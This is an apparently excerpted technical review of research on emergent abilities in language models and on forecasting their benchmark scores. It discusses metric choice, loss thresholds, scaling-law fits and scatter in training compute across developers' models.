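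The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most jumps will appear under a metric that most tasks use, whatever causes them. The better argument from BIG-bench may be that some jumps appear by chance. Its 220 or more tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families can be combined in tens of thousands of ways, and someone who searches that many graphs for sudden rises will find a few by luck.

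Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of various sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. In two further experiments, networks classified handwritten characters, and accuracy on single images improved predictably. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a group right, an "emergent" ability appeared. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules created every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not ruling out real ones.

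### Success rates too small to see

The model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. It has a 92% chance of getting no questions right on a test of 100, and a 45% chance on a test of 1,000. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 succeeds about once in a million attempts. On the 100-question test, both will usually score zero, so the graph is flat even though per-token accuracy improved greatly. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, including the smallest.

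Writing more questions is often impractical, so Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead collected more answers to each question in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. In their method, PassUntil, the model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so they could measure rates near one in 100,000. The method needs tasks on which blind guessing almost never works, because guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

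If the loss on the answer falls as a power of model size N, the success rate should be exp(−cN^−α), where c and α are constants for the task. Plotting ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N should then give a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found nearly straight lines for programming problems, questions about dates and naming films from strings of emoji. The largest model's results also fell close to lines fitted to the smaller models' results.

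The emoji task was a well-known example of emergence, so this is good evidence that performance was already rising where the curve looked flat. However, even the largest model named the right film in only about 0.26% of attempts, so the experiment measured only the slow climb before the supposed jump and ended well short of the jump itself.

### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

Hu and colleagues agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that finer measurement is needed, but they object to the change of metric. People who use a model mostly care about the whole answer, because a program with one wrong token may not run and a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. They can't tell from token edit distance when the whole answer will start to be right. The two positions are compatible. The underlying improvement can be smooth while the useful result arrives quickly, and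 a forecaster who understands the scoring rule can predict the useful result from the underlying improvement.

Wei and colleagues had considered the metrics a year earlier. On six BIG-bench tasks with jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models that scored near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to the all-or-nothing grading of each question, which only partly answers the objection. If models began to get different questions right at different scales, the average over hundreds of questions would rise gradually. For the average to rise sharply, many questions must change from wrong to right at about the same scale, and the grading rule doesn't explain why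 they would.

Some of Hu and colleagues' own results also don't fit the smooth account. They tested eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the doubly logarithmic graph curved instead of following the straight-line law, because success grew at an accelerating rate with model size. They call this accelerated emergence. The fact that the tasks take several steps doesn't explain it. They proved that a chain of steps with different rates of improvement bends the curve the other way, because easy steps bring quick gains at first and then the hardest step limits further progress.

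They propose instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task. A mechanism that improves quickly with scale may start out far worse than the others and then overtake them. The score then follows the steeper line. This kind of curve fitted the data better, but formulas with more constants usually do, and each task had only 20 questions. If this explanation is right, a forecaster who fits the early part of a curve is measuring a mechanism that larger models won't use.

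### Plotting scores against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed the horizontal axis instead of the vertical one, plotting benchmark scores against loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested each copy on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted each copy's scores against its loss, the points from all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave the same result.

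On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school math problems in English and Chinese), all models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. None of the 28 smaller runs, which used at most about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP each, got clearly above chance on those four.

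Du and colleagues still found the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they showed that this can happen without any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that puts full confidence in a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so a model can halve its error just by learning to be uncertain. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' test on LaMDA, because a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't show that a model is gradually learning the task.

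A threshold in loss also explains the thresholds in size and compute. When the number of training tokens is fixed, Du and colleagues write the loss as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the irreducible loss and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, it appears once N exceeds N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). The threshold in compute then depends on how the developer divides compute between model size and training tokens. An over-trained model needs more compute than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss, so it would also need more compute to gain the ability. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in ability, and the difference would show in their loss.

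Loss is therefore a better horizontal axis than compute for models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It is much worse for comparing models from different developers, whose tokenizers and training data differ. Suppose two models have the same total error of 500 nats on a passage. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and the second has a loss of 2.5. The models would be on opposite sides of Du and colleagues' threshold even though they predict the passage equally well.

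Du and colleagues suggest testing every model on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. This would solve the tokenizer problem but not fully solve the problem of different training data, since a model that has seen more text like the test passage will predict it better without being more capable in general. Outsiders can run the test only if the developer gives them access to the model's probabilities. Loss before fine-tuning also misses later improvements. Du and colleagues note that training a model to follow instructions can raise its scores on MMLU and math problems. The scores above a loss of 2.2 gave no sign of where the improvement would begin, so even a developer with perfect measurements would have to train a model past each threshold to find it.

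### Jumps within a single training run

Since 2025, research has moved from comparing finished models to tracking individual models as they train. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a set of public models with many saved checkpoints. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. In each run that learned the task, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The probability of a single token is continuous and does not depend on getting several tokens right in a row, so neither of Schaeffer and colleagues' main explanations applies.

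Chance largely determined when a model learned the task. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to the attention mechanism. When they copied a few attention patterns from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability.

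*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar effect in small models trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the scores clustered into a high group and a low group, depending on the random start. The same experiment could therefore show either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which run the researchers picked at each size. Most published scaling curves have one run per size, so some famous jumps may have been partly due to chance.

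These findings suggest how smooth trends and real jumps can coexist. If a training run's probability of acquiring a skill rises gradually with compute, the average over many runs rises gradually too. Scores on a benchmark that draws on hundreds of separate skills may also rise smoothly, because models acquire the skills at different times. A forecaster can then predict the average fairly well and still be wrong about a particular skill in a particular model. Developers of very large models can do little to reduce this risk, since they can't afford to repeat the run ten times.

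The experiments used tiny models and simple tasks, so they show that real jumps happen, but not how common they are in models as large as today's. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about metrics but reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a different objection from Lu and colleagues (2024), who attribute the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, many of the jumps on Wei and colleagues' list could be a single improvement in learning from examples, measured by different tests. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and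 that researchers still can't say which jumps in behavior come from changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Tasks that get worse

More compute can also lower a score. Researchers call this inverse scaling, or U-shaped scaling if the score later recovers. Wei and colleagues mention several cases. Larger models were more likely to memorize their training data, and on one test of social bias, they could be more biased when the question was ambiguous. On TruthfulQA, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. One might expect this from training on human text, since a better predictor of that text also predicts people's mistakes better. A lower loss would then go with a worse score, so plotting the score against loss instead of compute wouldn't remove the decline.

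Some of these declines may reverse. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Gopher's smaller models scored at chance and its largest scored more than 20% above it. The models and the form of the test both changed, so this isn't a clean U-shape. Instruction tuning, or further training on tasks phrased as instructions, shows a clearer reversal. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, it lowered the scores of models with up to 8 billion parameters and raised the score of a model with 68 billion. A developer who had tested it only on small models would have dropped a technique that helps larger ones. Extrapolating from the falling part of a U-shaped curve gets the direction of change wrong, which is a worse error than misjudging its speed.

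### Units on the vertical axis

A smooth curve can look as if it is speeding up or slowing down, depending on the unit. The table continues the example of the 20-token answer, assuming that the loss on each token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact answers | Log-odds of an exact answer |
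|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 0.03% | −8.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.8% | −4.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.5% | −1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 36.8% | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 77.9% | 1.3 |

Progress in percentage points accelerates for the first few steps and then slows down. Progress in log-odds slows down from the beginning, and progress on a logarithmic scale of loss is steady throughout. All three describe the same imaginary models, so whether their progress is accelerating depends on the unit.

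None of the commonly used units of capability is obviously the right one. A rise from 50% to 59% on a benchmark and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first removes less than a fifth of the errors and the second removes nine tenths of them. In log-odds, the second rise is more than six times as large. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 400 points always means ten-to-one odds of winning. But they measure how reliably one model beats another, so a model that is only slightly better every time can have a large lead.

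When an index combines many benchmarks, it is only an assumption that equal steps on it represent equal gains in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, is built on the assumption that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the model's capability rises past the benchmark's difficulty. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Even with time horizons, which are measured in hours, the size of a step depends on the axis. An increase from 8 hours to 16 is eight times as large as an increase from 1 to 2 on a linear axis, but the same size on a logarithmic one.

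A practical way to forecast is to fit the trend in whichever unit makes it straightest, then convert the result into the unit that matters for the decision, such as the share of programs that run. Claims about acceleration need more care, because changing the unit can create or remove acceleration. It can't reverse the order of two models or turn a flat stretch into a rise. Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stay at chance until the loss falls to about 2.2, and this would therefore hold in points or in log-odds, provided the test is large enough to tell a flat line from a very slow climb.

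## How well do small training runs predict a larger model's test scores?

Test scores are easiest to forecast when a developer trains small models and then a large one by the same method, because the models differ in little besides scale. Developers have closely predicted loss and a few chosen test scores this way across up to four orders of magnitude of compute. Forecasts for individual benchmarks are much less consistent, and in the same study some can be within a point of the actual score while others miss by ten.

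### Two routes from compute to a score

The two-step method predicts a loss from the scale of training, then predicts the score from that loss. The loss is usually a task loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answers on a benchmark. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, divide the negative logarithm of that probability by the answer's length in bytes, so that the result depends less on the tokenizer. They predict this loss from N and D with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, refitted for each benchmark, then convert it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

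accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here a and b set the highest and lowest scores, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k controls its steepness. The fitted curve for MMLU levels off at 26% when the loss is high, about the score expected from guessing. It passes 48% at a loss of 0.80 and 52% at a loss of 0.75, so an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 4 points. HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short description, has a steeper curve, and in the middle of that curve the same error would shift the predicted score by nearly 12 points.

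The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy straight to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. On a test where guessing gets 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. The formula has the same form as Hu and colleagues' law for success rates, with compute in place of model size. It also gives an S-shaped curve, but with only two constants per benchmark. It assumes that enough compute would bring a perfect score, which can't be true of a benchmark with mislabeled questions, so the researchers also offer a version with a lower ceiling.

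### Forecasts that came close

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known examples. The developers predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also predicted its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute. Krajewski and colleagues point out that this average improved smoothly even though results on single problems could get worse with scale. The method works only if every small model sometimes solves every problem, because a single pass rate of zero would make the average infinite. OpenAI didn't publish the small runs, so outsiders can't check how many other benchmarks the developers tried.

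Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used the two-step method to predict the score of the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The small runs used up to 10^22 FLOP and the target used 3.8 × 10^25. The forecast was only slightly too low. However, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the small runs, to fit the curve from loss to accuracy, so only the loss prediction was extrapolated all the way from the small runs to the target.

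Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably With Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They varied the ratio of tokens to parameters because earlier scaling laws mostly described compute-optimal models. They predicted the loss of two large runs, one of them heavily over-trained, from experiments that used about 300 times less compute. They also predicted the two models' average error on 17 benchmarks, but this required larger experiments, which used about 20 times less compute than the two runs.

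To forecast scores on individual benchmarks using little compute, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 models. The models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The targets were two models from OLMo 2, a family of openly published models. One had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 1% of the two targets' combined compute. The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points.

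| Benchmark | Questions | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. Predictions were good for the two benchmarks with the most questions, as one would expect if noise causes much of the error. The researchers had left out two other benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisy.

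They suggest that a developer can tell in advance which forecasts to distrust by checking how much the task loss fluctuates near the end of a small run. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy. But Winogrande was extreme on both measures, and without it the correlation is only about 0.33. The check may therefore be good only for identifying benchmarks where forecasts are very unreliable.

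Bhagia and colleagues also predicted the task loss from compute alone, rather than from N and D. Compute alone doesn't show whether a model was over-trained, and on MMLU the error in the predicted loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% for the smaller target and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the larger. But compute alone did much better on the two ARC benchmarks, and its average error over all eight benchmarks was slightly lower for both targets (about 4.4% against 5.2%, and 5.9% against 6.6%). One possible reason is that a formula with fewer constants is less likely to fit noise. Separating N from D seems to help mainly on benchmarks that are precise enough to show the difference.

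Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, ran the broadest test of the direct method, with 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main forecast, they kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 points, with errors ranging from half a point on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school math word problems). They also extended the law to other ratios by replacing A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β. The extended law's average error was 1.8 points on runs with more compute or a higher ratio than those in the fit.

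The distances that these forecasts covered differ a great deal:

| Forecast | Quantity predicted | Target's compute relative to the small runs | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss | 10,000 times | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval | 1,000 times | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times | 3.6 |
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss | 300 times | 2.5 |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average error on 17 benchmarks | 20 times | 1.3 |
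| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight separate benchmarks | 83 and 202 times | 1.9 and 2.3 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve separate benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 0.8 |

The forecasts that extrapolated furthest each predicted a single quantity that the developer chose to publish. The forecast that included the most benchmarks extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude.

### Which route is better?

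Krajewski and colleagues compared the two methods on their own data and found that the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the way a small mistake in the predicted loss grows when the steep curve converts it into a score.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from model size and the amount of training data in a single step, the average error was more than 30 points. But their one-step formula had seven constants, and they could fit it only to the final results of 16 runs. For CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve didn't depend on model size at all. The two-step method let them use about 1,400 intermediate checkpoints to fit the conversion from loss to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only two constants to dozens of runs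 and extrapolated over a much shorter distance.

The disagreement is therefore probably about how much data each formula needs. The direct law may work better for a developer with many runs at one fixed ratio, while one with a few runs at mixed ratios may need to predict the loss first and then use it to predict the test score.

### Benchmarks that don't follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' results, checking whether scores on each of 46 benchmarks followed the standard curve, a·e^(cL) + b, where L is the loss on a validation text. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) followed it closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, were too noisy to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

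Gadre and colleagues used the same set of models to forecast an average accurately. The two findings are compatible because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel when averaged. If 17 benchmarks had independent errors of equal size, the error of their average would be about a quarter of the error on each one. An accurate forecast of an average is therefore weak evidence that any particular benchmark in it is predictable.

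Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten benchmarks with those from DataDecide, a separate set of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained in 2025. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer options. The DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The software that Gadre and colleagues used had a wrong answer key for Social IQa. A scaling curve therefore describes scores on a particular version of a benchmark, run in a particular way.

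The format of the question can also hide progress. Bhagia and colleagues scored their models by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. The more familiar format lists the options and asks for a letter, and small models do no better than chance at this. In the 7-billion-parameter target, accuracy in the letter format rose rapidly on all the benchmarks at around 70,000 training steps. In the 13-billion-parameter target, it did so at around 20,000 steps. By the 6ND rule, the two models had used about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at those points. These figures are very close, but two models are too few to establish a threshold. The largest ladder run had used only 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Forecasts of the final MMLU scores in this format were accurate to within half a point, but they required checkpoints from the first half of the smaller target's training and the first quarter of the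 larger one's, which took much more compute than the ladder runs.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Even a perfect forecast of the task loss can fail to predict a multiple-choice score, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models With Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 4% and the three wrong ones 3%, 2% and 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 8% but one wrong answer 10%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower than the small model's, at 2.5 nats compared with 3.2, but it gets the question wrong.

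As a model improves, it learns what plausible answers look like, which can raise the probability of the wrong options along with the right one. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to know how probability shifts among all the options on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the logarithm of the correct answer's probability is closely related to compute. The relation is weaker for measures that compare that probability with the other options' probabilities, and weaker still for accuracy, which records only whether the correct option was the most probable.

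One possible remedy, which Bhagia and colleagues tried, is to include the wrong options in the intermediate loss. When they predicted accuracy from the targets' measured losses, this change reduced the average error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the complete forecast got much worse on MMLU, where the errors rose from less than 1 point to 9.0 and 10.4 points.

The reason is that the new loss varies so little. On PIQA, a two-option test of practical physical knowledge, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. A tiny error in the predicted loss therefore causes a large error in the predicted score. A good intermediate variable has to be both predictable from compute and informative about the score, and here the more informative one was harder to use.

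### Do Krajewski and Lourie contradict each other?

Krajewski and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the view that test scores are unpredictable, citing Lourie and colleagues as an example of that view. But the two groups mostly studied different conditions.

One difference is the choice of benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and fitted the law only to scores at least 5 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues used all 46 that Gadre and colleagues had tested, including tasks from BIG-bench, regardless of the models' scores. Gadre and colleagues' largest runs used less than 10^22 FLOP, so many of the models may have been too weak for the harder tasks. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task, and that scores on BIG-bench-style mixtures may show steps or reversals.

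The papers also define success differently. Lourie and colleagues checked whether the points lie on one particular curve. They counted S-shaped curves as irregular because these are hard to extrapolate, but the direct law is also S-shaped and might fit some of them. Krajewski and colleagues measured forecast error, but they extrapolated over such a short distance that even a wrong formula might produce only a small error.

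Some disagreement remains. Compounding errors can't explain the 28 irregular benchmarks, because Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against measured losses, not predicted ones. The direct law always predicts higher scores with more compute, so it can't describe a benchmark on which larger models do worse. A fair test would fit the law to all 46 benchmarks and use it to predict runs with at least ten times more compute. For now, it seems reasonable to trust a curve for a large benchmark on which small models already beat chance. For a benchmark chosen without these checks, 39% is a better starting estimate of the probability that the standard curve will fit.

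### Loss-to-loss laws

A model's loss on one kind of text can also predict its loss on another. Suppose the loss on web pages, L₁, and the loss on program code, L₂, both follow power laws above their own floors, so that L₁ − E₁ is proportional to C^−a and L₂ − E₂ is proportional to C^−b. Eliminating C gives

L₂ = E₂ + K(L₁ − E₁)^κ, where κ = b/a

This relation has the same form as the shifted power law that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found between models trained on different datasets. It doesn't include compute, so a forecaster can use it without knowing how much compute a model took. Task loss is also a loss on a particular kind of text, so a general validation loss can replace it. Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on C4, a large collection of web text, and the average error fell to about 2 points for the smaller target model and a little over 3 for the larger. Most of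 the improvement came from the two ARC benchmarks, and the forecasts got worse on five of the eight benchmarks.

The relation between loss and test score depends heavily on the training data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve. When they measured loss on program code, the C4 models scored much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

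Architecture seems to matter much less. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer. A better architecture therefore moves a model along the curve of score against loss, while different data moves the curve itself. Either change can shift a curve of score against compute.

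An experiment by Krajewski and colleagues shows how much training data can matter. They usually trained on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% math. When they trained on C4 alone, the direct law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and math stayed at chance throughout the range, up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Training compute alone would not reveal this difference between the two datasets.

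### Badly tuned small models

A forecast also goes wrong if the small models are poorly tuned. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted loss laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each scale. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could see no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

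Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning would therefore tend to hurt small models more and make the curve too steep, leading forecasters to expect too much from additional compute.

In the same experiments, six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable loss laws. This is compatible with the count having strongly affected Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size, because a formula can predict loss well and still be wrong about the best way to divide the compute.

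These experiments measured loss, and test scores are harder to predict. The researchers warn that the tuning problem also affects scaling laws for test scores, and is worse there. Poor tuning could explain some of the irregular benchmark results in earlier studies, although these experiments didn't test that.

### Adding other predictors

Two papers from 2026 get better forecasts by using more than compute or average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. The researchers trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the part already seen. The network also receives the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, because two models with the same average loss can make very different errors.

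Given the first 20% of a run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 points on 66 tasks. Ordinary S-shaped curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the run's true later losses. About 90% of the improvement came from the earlier accuracies and the flexible network, and about 10% from the token probabilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. But the method needs the first fifth of the large run, so the forecast extends over only a factor of five in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

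Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead have a candidate model read a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model). At each token, they record measures such as how uncertain the model is and whether the expert's next token is among its five most likely predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign increasing probability to the expert's steps, so these measures can improve while the score is still at chance. Combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible proxies, and the researchers choose one for each task by testing how well each extrapolates within the early data.

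They tested this on ten benchmarks during the training of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times the compute. The root-mean-square error was 2.4 points with the proxies, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

The proxies' advantage was uneven, as they gave the best predictions on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right. The test also seems to use the proxy's measured value at the end of training, which a forecaster would have to predict too. In a separate test, the proxies followed smooth power laws over about four times the compute. All the checkpoints came from a single run, so the results don't show that the same curves would hold across models of different sizes.

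Proxies work across much larger gaps in compute when the aim is to rank options rather than predict scores. Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank 25 training datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would score. With about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, the best proxy put more than 85% of dataset pairs in the right order. Ranking the datasets equally well by the small models' own test scores took more than a tenth of the larger model's compute.

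## Can different developers' models be placed on one compute axis?

Forecasters mostly want to compare finished models from different companies, which vary in their data, methods and amount of later training. These models' scores tend to rise with raw training compute, but with a great deal of scatter. Two models with nearly the same compute can differ by more than 30 points on the same test. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the scatter, each of which adds its own assumptions.

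### Scores against raw compute

A score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In its simplest form, this means assuming that the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b·log C

Here y is the score, a is the starting level, and b is the gain for each tenfold increase in compute. Owen's *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) is an early work on this question. According to Ruan and colleagues, Owen and Finnveden both investigated whether straight lines or S-shaped curves, fitted to compute or loss, could extrapolate benchmark scores. However, a and b differ from one model family to the next.

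Epoch AI has plotted scores on two hard benchmarks against its estimates of training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, most models below 10^24 FLOP scored near chance, or lower because they mishandled the question format. Above that point, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. The table lists some of the models.

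| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 29% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | 1.8 × 10^24 | – | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | – | 58% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% | 39% |
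| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% | 45% |

Three of these models used about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 22%, 39% and 58% on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 36-point gap between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to about a 130-fold difference in compute. Two of the three models came from Meta, three months apart.

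The compute figures are estimates. For Llama 3-70B, the 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a calculation from chip-hours gives 9.8 × 10^24, so Epoch AI took a value in between. GPT-4's figure has a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. But errors of this size can't explain the scatter. Even at the bottom of that interval, GPT-4 used more than four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2.5 and scored less than half as high on MATH Level 5.

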